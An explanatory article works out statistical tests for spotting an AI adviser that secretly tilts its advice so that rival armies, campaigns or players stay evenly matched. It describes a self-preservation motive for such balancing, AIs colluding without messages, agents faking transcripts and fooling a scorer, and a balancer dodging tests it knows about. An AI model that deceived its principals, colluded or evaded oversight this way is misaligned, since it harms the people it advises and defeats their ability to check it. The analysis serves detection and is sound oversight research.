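# Statistical signatures of an AI secretly balancing a contest between rivals

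## What secret balancing is and how a statistical test for it works

Secret balancing means covertly helping whichever rival is behind, so that a contest stays even or lasts longer. The contest can be a war, an arms race, an election campaign or a game. Two rivals may both come to rely on artificial intelligence (AI) systems for analysis and advice, and those systems could tilt the advice so that neither side wins. An AI with aims of its own might have reason to do this, because a clear winner would be free to restrict or replace it, while two frightened rivals may keep giving it more authority.

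No news report up to early December 2026 appears to describe a real case of secret balancing, and researchers have written very little about how to recognise one. A careful balancer would avoid recording what it was doing, but it would have more trouble hiding the course of the contest, such as who won each battle, how long the fighting lasted and what the advisers recommended at each turn. Wars also drag on and campaigns tighten for ordinary reasons, so an odd-looking record proves little until someone works out how unlikely it would be without balancing.

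### A shared adviser or two colluding ones

Secret balancing could take two forms. In one, a single AI system serves both rivals. It can act without an ally, but it has to know which rival is ahead. Copies of a model serving different customers do not ordinarily see each other's conversations, so they would have to work this out from public news or find a way to share information.

Rivals in American politics already share advisers in this sense. In AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), a survey of 213 members of the political consultants' trade association, 77% of Democratic consultants and 67% of Republican ones used OpenAI's ChatGPT. In another survey of campaign professionals, reported by the newsletter Anchor Change, 43% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans used ChatGPT, while 82% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans used Anthropic's Claude. The surveys differ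 on which party used ChatGPT more, but in both, at least two in five respondents from each party used it. Most of the work was research, news monitoring and drafting. Only 22% in the Anchor Change figures used AI to target voters, which leaves less room for tilting a race than the adoption numbers might suggest.

Armies have shared a model in a looser way. Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) reported that research institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army had built a tool for potential military applications on Llama, a family of models that Meta makes openly available. That same month Meta was offering Llama to the US government and its contractors, and Fortune (2024) reported that the arms maker Lockheed Martin was using it for code generation and data analysis. Anyone can download an open model, modify it and run it on private machines. Two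 armies that do so have advisers built from the same model but with no communication between them. These advisers could well make the same mistakes without any plan to do so, which matters for one of the signatures below.

The other form involves two separate AI systems that each claim loyalty to their own side while secretly cooperating with each other. Their motive is less obvious. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an online essay, argues that powerful parties often settle their differences at the expense of a weaker one, even when they hate each other, because they can negotiate with each other faster and more often than the weaker party can negotiate with either. Its main example is a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers against each other. The powers meet several times between the tribe's meetings with either one, and each can outbid the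 tribe's offer. The essay argues that advanced AI systems would have the same advantages over people. They might hide messages in ordinary text, or need no messages at all if each could predict which bargain the other would accept.

One reader commented on the essay that AIs with different goals are natural rivals, and that those partly aligned with human interests would form a coalition around those interests, much as the Allies did in the Second World War. The reader and the essay disagree largely about whether any of the AIs would be loyal enough to people to expose the others. But if the essay is right that AIs can strike bargains without exchanging messages, intercepting communications would not reveal the collusion, and investigators would have to rely on the AIs' behaviour.

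There is some evidence that AI agents can find one another when their operators mean to keep them apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board during a hacking test in July 2026, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two models took part, though one accounted for only about 5% of the activity. All of the agents ran at one company, reached each other through a shared software store, and had the same goal of fooling the test's automatic scorer. Copies of an AI working for rival armies would probably have no such meeting place and would be under instructions to defeat each other.

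### The race ending of *AI 2027*

The published story closest to secret balancing is the "race" ending of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month forecast of AI development with two endings. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that much of it is guesswork. In the "race" ending, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, deploys Agent-5, a system whose real purpose is to make the world safe for its predecessor, Agent-4. A Chinese company, DeepCent, trails by a few months. By the end of 2027, Agent-5 is becoming a trusted adviser to most senior American officials.

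In 2028 DeepCent's model works out what Agent-5 is doing. The two systems have different goals but agree to support each other's interests against the humans. Agent-5 then persuades the American military that China is building drones, hypersonic missiles and the means for an AI-assisted nuclear first strike, and the Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Both countries arm rapidly, with AI directing the factories. The AIs later propose a peace treaty, which is a bargain between themselves, under which a jointly designed successor replaces them both. The successor kills almost everyone in 2030.

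The AIs in this story collude and give matching advice, as a secret balancer of wars might. But none of them helps the side that is behind, and the secret agreement does not aim to keep the race level. The arms race stops once the AIs have what they need from it.

In December 2027, before the secret agreement, a few people in the story warn that Agent-5 is gathering power. Their evidence is that its advice arguably plays down the case for actions that would go against its interests. Nobody listens, because the evidence is circumstantial and earlier alarms about AI had come to nothing. This is a plausible guess at how such a warning would be received, and the sceptics have a point. The critics don't know how often an honest adviser would have played down the same arguments, so they have only an impression that the advice is slanted.

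### Three suspected signatures and who could see them

The most obvious sign of a balancer would be a contest that stays closer, or lasts longer, than the strength of the two sides would suggest. To measure this, an analyst can divide the contest into engagements, which are single scored events such as a battle, a vote, a game or a basket. The lead is the number of engagements one side has won (or points it has scored) minus the other side's. A balancer would pull the lead back towards zero whenever it grew. Exhaustion or overstretched supply lines might do the same, and two well-matched rivals can stay close without any help.

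Mirrored errors are matching mistakes made by both sides, such as two opposing general staffs misjudging the same river crossing in the same week. They prolong a contest because neither side can exploit the other's blunder. But they are an imperfect sign of balancing. A system helping the trailing side would more naturally give bad advice only to the leader, and two honest advisers trained on similar material may make the same mistakes.

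The remaining signature is advice that favours prolonging the conflict. An adviser might recommend another offensive to the winning side and further resistance to the losing side, and find fault with every settlement offer. Some of that advice will be sound. It becomes suspicious if it stays the same whatever the facts, or if both sides receive it when a settlement would clearly have suited one of them.

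How much of this anyone could check depends on what information they have. A rival acting alone has its own AI's advice, its own decisions and the public course of the contest. It probably also knows its own strength better than any outsider does, which helps it judge who should have been winning. It cannot look for mirrored errors, because it does not have the enemy's briefings.

Two rivals who pooled their records could compare the briefings. In the *AI 2027* story, this would have shown them that the two arguments for rearmament matched. But each government would have to show the other its war plans, so in a real war the comparison would most likely have to wait until the fighting was over. Political campaigns and companies might be able to compare records sooner if a court or regulator compelled both sides to disclose them.

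Outsiders, such as historians or neutral states, usually have only results like dates, casualties, votes and scores, so they cannot test the advice directly. But they can collect data on hundreds of contests of the same kind and find out how long such contests normally last, which a belligerent cannot learn from its own experience of one war.

The AI's developer may be best placed to detect secret balancing. It may have transcripts of the advice, and it can rerun the same situation with the two sides swapped to see whether the model helps whichever side is behind. In the other ending of Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario *AI 2027*, researchers isolate frozen copies of Agent-4 and ask each the same questions. The copies' lies contradict one another, and the company shuts the system down. Those contradictions are far stronger evidence than slanted advice, and they come from access to the model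 rather than from the record of any contest.

Real developers may see much less. Anthropic said in an April 2026 court filing that it has no visibility into its models and cannot shut them off once the Pentagon has deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). It added that the Pentagon can test the models beforehand. A full investigation would then need both the developer's model and the customer's transcripts. Transcripts can also be false. In about 7% of the roughly 1,300 that METR examined, an agent had made it look as though it ran one command when it had run another. The cases METR found were small trials that were easy to spot, but it could not rule out having missed subtler ones. If two colluding systems come from different countries, each developer has at best half of the evidence.

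### The statistical terms, with a weighted coin

Suppose a gambler suspects that a coin is weighted towards heads, and flips it 100 times. To judge whether the result is strange, she needs a null model, a description of what would happen if nobody were interfering. This is easy for a coin because each flip would land heads with probability one half, regardless of earlier flips. The average result would be 50 heads, but exactly 50 comes up only about 8% of the time, so some unevenness is normal.

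She also needs to fix a rule in advance, such as calling the coin weighted if it shows 59 heads or more. A fair coin does that about 4.4% of the time. This is the rule's false alarm rate, or how often a test flags a contest in which nobody interfered. If the coin is weighted to land heads 60% of the time, it will reach 59 heads in about 62% of trials. This is the test's power, or how often it flags a contest in which someone did interfere. The rule would miss the weighted coin in the other 38%. A stricter rule of 65 heads lowers the false alarm rate to about 0.2%, but it also lowers the power to about 18%. With the number of flips fixed, changing the threshold to make one kind of mistake less likely makes the other more likely.

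A rule of this kind gives a yes or a no. The likelihood ratio says how strongly a particular result points one way: it is how many times more probable the observed record is under interference than without it. If the coin shows 60 heads and 40 tails, the ratio for the 60% coin against a fair one is

(0.6⁶⁰ × 0.4⁴⁰) ÷ 0.5¹⁰⁰ ≈ 7.5.

So the record is seven and a half times more probable if the coin is weighted. But that ratio depends on the weighting she has in mind. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the same 60 heads give a ratio of about 0.8, which is slight evidence for a fair coin. Someone who accuses an AI of balancing a war likewise has to say roughly how strongly it was intervening before the record can count for or against the charge.

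The gambler's conclusion should also depend on the base rate, which is how common interference is among contests of this kind. If one coin in a hundred is weighted, 60 heads still leave the odds at about 13 to 1 that hers is fair. For AI balancing, the base rate is unknown because there are no known cases to count.

A balancer, though, is like a coin that lands 60% of the time on whichever face is behind, and evenly when the two are level. The total for such a coin stays near 50 and would reach 59 heads less than once in a thousand trials, so the gambler's rule would clear it more often than it clears a fair coin. A better test is to count how often the trailing face comes up next. Over 100 flips made while one face is ahead, the trailing face comes up about 50 times with a fair coin and about 60 with the balancing coin, and the figures for false alarms and power stay the same. A fair coin's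 lead wanders freely, as a random walk, and a pull back towards zero is a departure from that. The null model is harder to specify for a war because troops, supplies and morale carry over from one battle to the next, which can produce a pull or a runaway lead even when nobody interferes.

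## Theory: what a hidden balancer would do to the record of a contest

A lead that wanders freely, like that of the fair coin, is also a reasonable null model for a contest between equals. In this model, two well-matched rivals fight a series of engagements, each worth one point, and each side has a 50% chance of winning the next one whatever has happened so far. Real wars break all of these assumptions, but the model can be solved exactly, and adding a balancer to it shows which features of the record would change and by how much.

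### Why a fair contest looks lopsided

If the lead is L, the next engagement makes it either L + 1 or L − 1. The average of (L + 1)² and (L − 1)² is L² + 1, so the squared lead grows by one per engagement on average. After n engagements the average squared lead is n, and the typical lead, defined as its square root, is √n. The typical lead is therefore 10 after 100 engagements and 100 after 10,000, even though neither side is better.

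The lead also returns to zero less often than most people would guess. The chance of a tie after 2k engagements is roughly 1/√(πk), and adding these chances gives about √(2n/π) ties in n engagements. For 100 engagements the formula gives 8, a little above the exact average of 7. Only about half of the ties lead to a change of leader, since either side is equally likely to win the next engagement. Because the number of ties grows with √n, a contest 100 times as long has only about 10 times as many.

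Feller (1957), in *An Introduction to Probability Theory and Its Applications*, shows how unevenly two rivals can share the lead in a fair contest. By the arcsine law, the chance that a given side leads for less than a fraction x of a long contest is about (2/π) × arcsin √x. Setting x to 0.2 and doubling the result to count both sides gives about a 59% chance that one rival leads for at least four fifths of the time. Each side leads for between 40% and 60% of the time in only about 13% of fair contests. Half of all fair contests have no tie in their second half.

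Feller also printed the record of 10,000 simulated coin tosses, in which the lead changed hands 78 times. The trained statisticians he asked expected many more changes, but a fair coin produces more than 78 only about 12% of the time. This mistake would help a balancer, because someone who expects a fair contest to be close will be suspicious of an ordinary one-sided record and may not question one that a balancer has kept level.

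The random walk describes some real contests well. Clauset, Kogan and Redner (2015), in *Safe Leads and Lead Changes in Competitive Team Sports*, compared it with more than 40,000 games of basketball, American football and ice hockey. The fit was best in basketball, where the time each team spent in the lead and the moment of the last tie both followed the arcsine law. They had to adjust the model because a basketball team that scores gives up the ball, so the other team usually scores next. This raises the expected number of ties per game from about 8 to 10.2. The actual average was 9.4. An analyst who didn't make this adjustment would have found more ties than expected and might have suspected that someone was keeping the games close.

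### Adding a balancer

Now let a balancer help the trailing side in proportion to how far it is behind, so that

chance that the trailing side wins the next engagement = 1/2 + κ × deficit.

The number κ (kappa) measures how strongly the balancer helps the trailing side. With κ = 0.02, a side that is one behind wins the next engagement 52% of the time, and a side that is five behind wins it 60% of the time. This tendency for the trailing side to win more often as its deficit grows is a restoring force. The formula applies only up to a deficit of 1/(2κ), here 25, where the trailing side becomes certain to win.

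The squared lead still gains one per engagement from chance, but it now loses 4κL² on average because the leader wins less often:

average of the new L² = (1 − 4κ) × L² + 1.

When L² reaches 1/(4κ), the gain and the loss cancel, so the variance of the lead levels off there. For κ = 0.02 that value is 12.5, which corresponds to a typical lead of about 3.5. The typical lead is already 3.3 after 25 engagements, compared with 5 in a fair contest, and after 100 it is 3.5, compared with 10.

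A restoring force can exist without anyone intending it. Feller describes an imaginary experiment by the physicists Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest, in which molecules are spread over two containers and one randomly chosen molecule moves to the other container at each step. The fuller container usually loses one because it holds more molecules. With 50 molecules in total, the number in one container minus 25 behaves exactly like the lead in a contest with κ = 0.02. An army that has to garrison everything it captures might be pulled back in a similar way. Gabel and Redner (2012), in *Random Walk Picture of Basketball Scoring*, measured a weak force of the same form in professional basketball.

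### How long the contest lasts

Suppose the contest ends when one side leads by 10. To find its average length, let T(k) be the average number of engagements it takes for a lead of k to become k + 1 for the first time. From a tied score this always takes one engagement, so T(0) = 1. From a lead of k, the leader may win at once. If it loses, the lead drops to k − 1, and the leader needs T(k − 1) engagements on average to get back to k and then another T(k) to reach k + 1. So

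T(k) = 1 + (1/2 + κk) × [T(k − 1) + T(k)],

which rearranges to

T(k) = [1 + (1/2 + κk) × T(k − 1)] ÷ (1/2 − κk).

Each value gives the next, and the average length of the contest is the sum from T(0) to T(9).

| Lead to be extended by one | Engagements needed, fair contest | Engagements needed, κ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 5 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 7 | 9.8 |
| 4 | 9 | 15.9 |
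| 5 | 11 | 26.3 |
| 6 | 13 | 45.6 |
| 7 | 15 | 83.8 |
| 8 | 17 | 165.6 |
| 9 | 19 | 354.9 |
| Total | 100 | 712 |

The balancer barely affects the early stages. About half of the 712 engagements come after one side first leads by nine, because the leader keeps losing ground and having to regain it before reaching a lead of ten. The balancing coin from the previous section, which favours the trailing side by 60 to 40 whatever the deficit, would stretch the same contest to 630 engagements. The exact pattern of help therefore makes only a modest difference to the contest's length.

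The chance that a fair contest lasts more than n engagements is about 1.27 × 0.9877ⁿ, or about one in 5,000 for n = 712. This is strong evidence of balancing only if we know how large a lead would end the contest. If the rivals would have fought on until one of them led by 27, a fair contest would last 729 engagements on average. In a war, nobody knows in advance how large an advantage will make the other side give up.

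The analyst also has to know how well matched the rivals are. Without interference, a stronger side that wins 60% of the time would reach a lead of 10 after about 48 engagements. With the same balancer (κ = 0.02), the contest lasts about 128 engagements, close to the 100 expected of a fair contest between equals. An observer who took the two sides for equals would see nothing odd in that length. The lead would be drawn towards 5, where the help exactly cancels the stronger side's advantage, rather than hovering around zero. So a balancer may be hardest to notice from the results in the contests where it makes the most difference to who wins.

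### Signatures in the results

The most direct signature is a capped lead. If two equal rivals fight exactly 100 engagements with no finishing line, one side ends up at least 10 ahead in 37% of fair contests and in about 1% of contests with κ = 0.02. The lead also stops spreading out when a balancer props up a much weaker side, but it settles around a value other than zero.

A balancer also produces more ties and lead changes than a fair contest would have. The same balancer raises the average number of ties in 100 engagements from 7 to 12, but chance alone often produces a larger difference. The gap widens in longer contests because the average number of ties grows with √n in a fair contest and in proportion to n in a balanced one. Over 1,000 engagements, the averages are about 24 and 113. Ties also continue later in balanced contests. About half of fair contests have no tie in the last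 50 of 100 engagements, compared with about one in twelve balanced contests.

The hazard rate here is the chance that a contest still going on ends in the next engagement. *Hazard-rate representation for Phase-Type distributions* gives it as a sum over all positions, where each term is the chance that a surviving contest is in that position times the chance that it ends from there. In this model a contest can end only from a lead of nine. A fair contest that has lasted a long time stands at nine about 2.5% of the time, and the leader then wins half of the next engagements, so the hazard rate is about 1.2%. A balanced contest stands at nine only about 0.45% of the time, and the leader then wins 32% of the next engagements, so the hazard rate is about 0.14%.

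Both of these rates start at zero, rise and level off. A steady balancer makes the hazard rate of a single contest low, but does not make it fall. The rate falls when an analyst pools many contests and only some are balanced. If one contest in ten has a balancer with κ = 0.02 and the rest are fair, the pooled hazard rate falls from about 1% after 100 engagements to 0.5% after 300 and 0.16% after 600. By then nearly all the fair contests have ended, and most of those still running are balanced.

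Any other mixture of quick and slow contests has the same effect. Aalen and Gjessing (2001), in *Understanding the Shape of the Hazard Rate*, give the example of divorce, whose risk rises after the wedding and later declines, and warn that such curves need not describe how the risk develops for any one couple. They also model survival as the time a wandering process takes to reach a boundary, which is how the contest here ends. For wars, a falling hazard rate might mean only that some pairs of rivals were more stubborn than others. A rate that fell within a group of contests that were alike at the start would be better evidence of a balancer, for instance one that became more active as the fighting went on.

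### Help that changes sides

A restoring force produces capped leads, frequent ties and low hazard rates, but it can arise by itself, as it does with the Ehrenfests' molecules. An analyst who can see only the results may be able to show that something is pulling the lead back, but not what it is. To identify the cause, the analyst has to examine the help the rivals received.

A secret ally of one side would help that side whether it was winning or losing, and an honest adviser to both would try equally hard for each. A balancer has to track which side is ahead and move its help to the side that has fallen behind whenever the lead changes. Exhaustion and long supply lines can weaken whichever side is ahead, but they do not give anyone better intelligence or better plans. Help that switches sides with the lead is therefore the most specific of the signatures, because the fewest innocent processes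 would produce it.

Experts could test for a hidden balancer by grading the advice given before each engagement without knowing the score. If a balancer was at work, the advice to each side should be worse when that side was ahead and better when it was behind. A rival acting alone can check half of this pattern in its own files, but that would not rule out an adviser that favours the other side and sabotages any lead the rival takes. With both sides' files, it is easy to tell such an adviser from a balancer.

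The same pattern can arise without a hidden balancer. A side in trouble may ask more questions, supply more detail or follow its adviser more closely. A winning army may also face harder problems, such as how to occupy a hostile city. An arms dealer may sell to the more desperate side because it pays more. Graders could allow for some of this by comparing answers to similar questions. Each lead change also gives only one chance to see the help switch sides, and a fair contest of 100 engagements has only three or four lead changes on average.

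A balancer could blur the pattern by helping late, helping only occasionally, or sometimes helping the leader. Each of these weakens the restoring force, so the balancer would have to accept a greater risk that one rival wins.

### A forecaster who does not know about the balancer

Researchers can also look for a restoring force without a full model of the contest, by using forecasts that people made during it, such as betting odds or an intelligence agency's estimates of who would win. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) starts from the fact that a rational forecaster cannot predict which way she will next change her mind, because if she expected to be more confident tomorrow, she should already be more confident today.

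Let π be her probability that a given side will win. Augenblick and Rabin measure her uncertainty as π(1 − π), which is 0.25 at even odds and zero when the outcome is certain. They measure movement by squaring every change in π and adding up the squares. If π changes to π′ in one step, then

movement − reduction in uncertainty = (2π − 1) × (π − π′).

The average of the last bracket is zero for a rational forecaster, so her total movement should on average equal the total reduction in her uncertainty. If she starts at 50% and eventually learns who won, her movement should average 0.25, whatever kind of information she received. If movement exceeds uncertainty reduction on average, her forecasts tend to drift back towards 50%.

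In the contest that ends at a lead of 10, a forecaster who thinks it is fair should put the leader's chance of winning at 50% plus 5 percentage points for each engagement of lead. Each engagement then moves her forecast by 0.05 and adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the movement. A fair contest lasts 100 engagements on average, so the expected movement is 0.25, which equals the reduction in uncertainty, as it should. If the contest is secretly balanced with κ = 0.02, it lasts 712 engagements on average. She still forecasts as if it were fair, so the expected movement is 1.78, about seven times the reduction in uncertainty.

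She consistently overestimates the leader's chances. At a lead of five she gives the leader a 75% chance, but the balancer has reduced it to about 54%. At a lead of nine she gives 95%, when the true figure is about 76%. A forecaster who knew about the balancer would stay close to 50% until the very end, and her movement would average 0.25 again. The test therefore detects balancing only when the forecasts don't account for it. Bettors who had watched many balanced contests might learn to discount a lead without knowing why, and their odds would pass the test. If the suspected AI also supplied the forecasts, it could report ones that passed.

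Augenblick and Rabin also work out how much movement would be suspicious in a single contest. They prove that for any rational forecaster who starts at 50%, movement exceeds about 2.07 at most 5% of the time. They suspect from simulations that the true limit is nearer 1.31. The average balanced contest in the example falls between these two limits, and about 31% of such contests would exceed 2.07. The limits are cautious because they have to hold for every possible kind of contest, which also means they can be used without a model of this one.

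The method can be applied to an unfinished contest. If one side is two ahead after 300 engagements, the unaware forecaster's movement is 0.75 and her uncertainty has fallen by only 0.01. But even fair contests are likely to show a lot of movement if they are still undecided after 300 engagements. An analyst would therefore have to choose the period to examine in advance and include the contests that finished early.

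*Martingale Score* (2025) tests the same property by checking whether a language model's starting belief predicts how that belief will change. If the model's existing beliefs tended to harden, the relationship would be positive. In the balanced contest it is negative, with a slope of −2κ, or −0.04 here, so an analyst could estimate the balancer's strength from the forecasts alone.

The main difficulty is that real forecasters aren't fully rational. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found about 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified. In the example above, a weak balancer with κ of about 0.0027 would produce the same excess. It would give a side that was nine behind a 52.4% chance of winning the next engagement. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found in *Overinference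 from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) that people overreact to weak evidence, and a long war of minor battles would supply plenty of it.

Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came much closer to the rational standard. After Augenblick and Rabin removed very rapid price changes that looked like trading noise, movement and uncertainty reduction in its sports markets were nearly equal on average. Such odds would make a better baseline than individual opinions. However, errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, and these markets did overreact early in events and underreact later.

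Random errors in the forecasts also add movement. If each stated probability contains an independent error with variance σ², the errors add an average of 2σ² to the movement at each step. If σ is only two percentage points, this adds 0.0008 to the 0.0025 per engagement in the example, an excess of 32% even without a balancer. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) deals with the same inflation when it applies the test to language-model agents. Anyone using an AI's probabilities to look for balancing would first need to ask it the same question repeatedly and measure how much its answers vary.

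## Theory: how much data a test needs and what data alone cannot settle

The test used earlier for the balancing coin counts how often the side that is behind at the start of an engagement wins it. Suppose a balancer raises that side's chance of winning from 1/2 to 1/2 + δ (delta). For the balancing coin, δ was 0.10. The smaller δ is, the more engagements the test needs to distinguish the balancer's effect from chance.

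### How many engagements a test needs

With n such engagements, the count in a fair contest averages n/2 and has a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of √n/2. A test with a 5% false alarm rate flags any count more than 1.645 standard deviations above n/2. The balancer raises the average by nδ. The test will catch it 80% of the time if the new average lies another 0.842 standard deviations above the threshold, so

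nδ = (1.645 + 0.842) × √n/2, which gives n ≈ 1.55/δ².

The table also shows the numbers for a stricter test that flags only one fair contest in 1,000. Both columns assume 80% power.

| Trailing side's chance of winning | Engagements needed, 5% false alarms | Engagements needed, 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (δ = 0.10) | 155 | 387 |
| 55% (δ = 0.05) | 618 | 1,546 |
| 52% (δ = 0.02) | 3,865 | 9,662 |

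Halving δ quadruples the data needed, while cutting the false alarm rate fifty-fold takes only two and a half times as much. These figures assume that the analyst chose one test in advance, since anyone who searches for many odd patterns will find some by chance. The 5% and 80% are conventions. Manski (2026) points out in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that the theory of testing does not justify the usual error rates or account for how much harm each error does. A government that could lose a war by trusting a treacherous adviser, or by dismissing a good one, may want to set its own error rates.

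Few wars come near these numbers. *Interstate War Battle dataset (1823–2003)* (Min, 2021) lists 1,708 battles in 97 wars between states, about 18 per war. With 18 battles, the formula gives a detectable δ of 0.29, so the trailing side would have to win nearly four fifths of the time for the test to detect a balancer. Combining all 1,708 battles lowers the detectable δ to 0.03, but only if every war had a balancer. If one war in ten had one, δ in those wars would again have to be about 0.30.

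Smaller actions are much more numerous. Ukraine's General Staff counted 113 combat engagements on 2 December 2026 (UA.News, *The General Staff has released a map of combat operations in Ukraine*, 2026) and 178 on 4 December (Interfax-Ukraine, *Kostiantynivka sector sees 19 clashes since start of day*). At that pace, a war produces 3,865 engagements in about a month. But clashes on the same day share weather, ammunition and orders. If the results of any two have a correlation of 0.1, 150 clashes carry about as much information as nine independent ones, and it would take more than a year to collect as much information as 3,865 independent clashes would provide. The analyst would also have to score each clash and decide which side was trailing, using counts that one of the belligerents publishes.

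An election campaign ends in a single result, but weekly polls over a year would give about 50 changes to score, enough to detect a δ of 0.18. However, polls contain random error, so a poll that happens to overstate a lead is usually followed by one showing a smaller lead, which looks just like a restoring force. An arms race scored once a year for 40 years would give 40 engagements, enough to detect a δ of 0.20, but a country that has fallen behind has its own reasons to build faster.

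### A limit on every test of the results

A more sophisticated test might use the timing of lead changes or the length of the contest, but the record of wins and losses limits how well any test can perform. The largest possible gap between a test's power and its false alarm rate is the total variation distance between the probabilities of the possible records with and without a balancer. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the two explanations.

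The divergence is convenient because it adds up from one engagement to the next. For a single toss of a fair coin against a weighted one, a calculation in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives −½ ln(1 − 4δ²), which is about 2δ² when δ is small. After n engagements the total is at most about 2nδ², and therefore

power − false alarm rate ≤ √(½ × 2nδ²) = δ√n, approximately.

This holds for any pattern of help, steady or occasional, that never changes the probability of winning a single engagement by more than δ. With n = 100 and δ = 0.02, the limit is 0.2, so a test with a 5% false alarm rate has at most 25% power. The earlier rule of flagging 59 or more wins has about 10% power.

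Help too weak to detect can still have a large effect on an even contest. If it always went to the same side, that side's chance of winning most of the 100 engagements would rise from 50% to about 66%. If it always went to the trailing side, the contest that ends at a lead of ten would last 133 engagements on average instead of 100.

Investigators who want their verdicts to agree need still more data. *On the Structure of Replicable Hypothesis Testers* (2025) uses Pinsker's inequality to study coin tests whose verdicts on two separate sets of tosses may differ in at most a small fraction ρ of cases, whatever the coin's true weighting. The number of tosses required grows at least as fast as 1/(ρδ)², so halving the permitted disagreement quadruples the minimum.

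### How often a flag is right

Suppose one contest in 1,000 has a balancer. Among 100,000 contests, 100 have one, and a test with 80% power flags 80 of them. At a 5% false alarm rate, the test also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 fair contests. Only 80 of the 5,075 flagged contests, or 1.6%, have a balancer. If the false alarm rate is 0.1%, the test flags about 100 fair contests, and 44% of the flagged contests have a balancer.

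Lie detectors have the same problem. Fienberg (2002), in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, presented the findings of a US National Academies committee on using them to screen government staff. His example was an agency with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight spies would flag about 1,600 people, nearly all of them innocent. A test set to flag only about 40 innocent people would catch two spies. The committee rejected both options. Its full report, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (National Research Council, 2003), adds that an agency would have to stall the careers of many loyal employees or pay for a long investigation to find the few real threats. A government that replaced its AI adviser after every flag would face similar disruption and expense, possibly in the middle of a war.

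These results depend heavily on the unknown base rate. If one contest in ten had a balancer, 64% of the flags from the 5% test would be right. Unlike spies, many AI advisers are copies of the same model, so a model that balances one contest probably balances others. The base rate may therefore be close to zero for most models and high for a few, which is a reason to test together all the contests that a model has advised on.

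### When the innocent pull is unknown

A longer record reduces error from chance but doesn't correct a wrong null model. Manski distinguishes statistical imprecision, which disappears as a sample grows, from identification problems, which remain however large the sample is. Only better data or stronger assumptions can reduce an identification problem.

Suppose that over an almost unlimited record the trailing side wins 54% of engagements, and historians believe that exhaustion and long supply lines alone would give it between 50% and 55%. Those causes and the AI's help together add up to the four percentage points above 50%, but the record doesn't show how much each contributed, so the AI may have contributed anything from nothing to all four. If the trailing side had won 57%, at least two points would need some other explanation. Manski calls this partial identification, meaning that the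 evidence narrows the answer to a range but not to a single value.

Innocent causes can also favour the leader. If victories bring captured supplies and new recruits, the trailing side might win only 45% of engagements without help. A balancer that added five percentage points would then make the record look like a series of fair coin tosses. Long stalemates are also hard to interpret. Min found suggestive evidence that new battlefield results promote negotiated settlements and that stagnation undermines them, so a stalemate may prolong itself even without a balancer.

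Medical statisticians can measure how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain a finding away. *A Randomization-Based Method for Evaluating Time-Varying Treatment Effects* (Lee and Lee, 2024) applies this approach to 1,474 matched pairs of older Koreans, each pairing a socially active person with an inactive one, to study whether social activity prolongs life. Healthier people may be more active to begin with, so the analysis measures how much such a hidden difference would have to change the odds of being the active member before it could account for the result. Even with unlimited data, the test can rule out hidden biases only up to a certain size, called the design sensitivity.

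A trailing side that wins 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1, so any ordinary cause that multiplies even odds by 1.5 could account for the whole effect. At 52%, a factor of 1.08 would be enough. Someone who accuses an AI of balancing a war should be able to explain why no ordinary cause is that strong.

An analyst who measures every relevant circumstance, such as troop numbers and ammunition, still needs further assumptions to test whether the lead predicts the next result after allowing for them. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved this for continuous measurements. If a test keeps its false alarm rate below 5% for every possible innocent relationship, its power is also at most 5%, whatever the real effect. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) explains that for any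 real effect, there is an innocent arrangement that such a test cannot distinguish from it. To gain any power, the analyst has to exclude some innocent arrangements in advance, for example by assuming that a small change in ammunition has only a small effect on the result.

All of this assumes that the balancer does not adjust its behavior to the test. An AI that knows which test its overseers use may avoid triggering it.

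### Pooling the rivals' records

Rivals who pool their records can each see the advice the AI gave the other side and what the other side knew about its own strength, which narrows the range of innocent explanations. Pooling adds no engagements, because both sides fought the same ones. But both sets of advice concern the same conditions, such as the same river crossing in the same weather, so comparing them removes some of the variation caused by some engagements being harder to plan than others.

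Grading the advice can require much less data than testing the results. Suppose graders who don't know the score find the trailing side's advice better on average by half a standard deviation of the differences. By the same calculation as before, a test needs 6.18/0.5², or about 25 engagements. If the better advice raises that side's chance of winning by only two percentage points, a test of the results needs 3,865, because battlefield luck adds noise to the results but not to the advice. Investigators would still have to rule out the innocent reasons for such a difference in advice, described earlier.

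### Withholding advice at random

A rival acting alone can run an experiment instead. Its AI records advice for every decision, and a random draw determines whether the commander sees it. Exhaustion and supply lines affect decisions made with and without the advice equally on average, so their effects cancel out of the comparison even if nobody knows how large they are.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge deciding whether to require cash bail saw an algorithm's recommendation in about half of roughly 1,900 cases, chosen at random. Nobody can tell how many people who had to post cash bail would have offended if released without it, so the judge's error rate is unknown in both groups. But random selection makes the share of people who would have offended the same in both groups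 on average, so it cancels out when one error rate is subtracted from the other. The judge agreed with the algorithm 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing its recommendation, but did not make significantly fewer mistakes.

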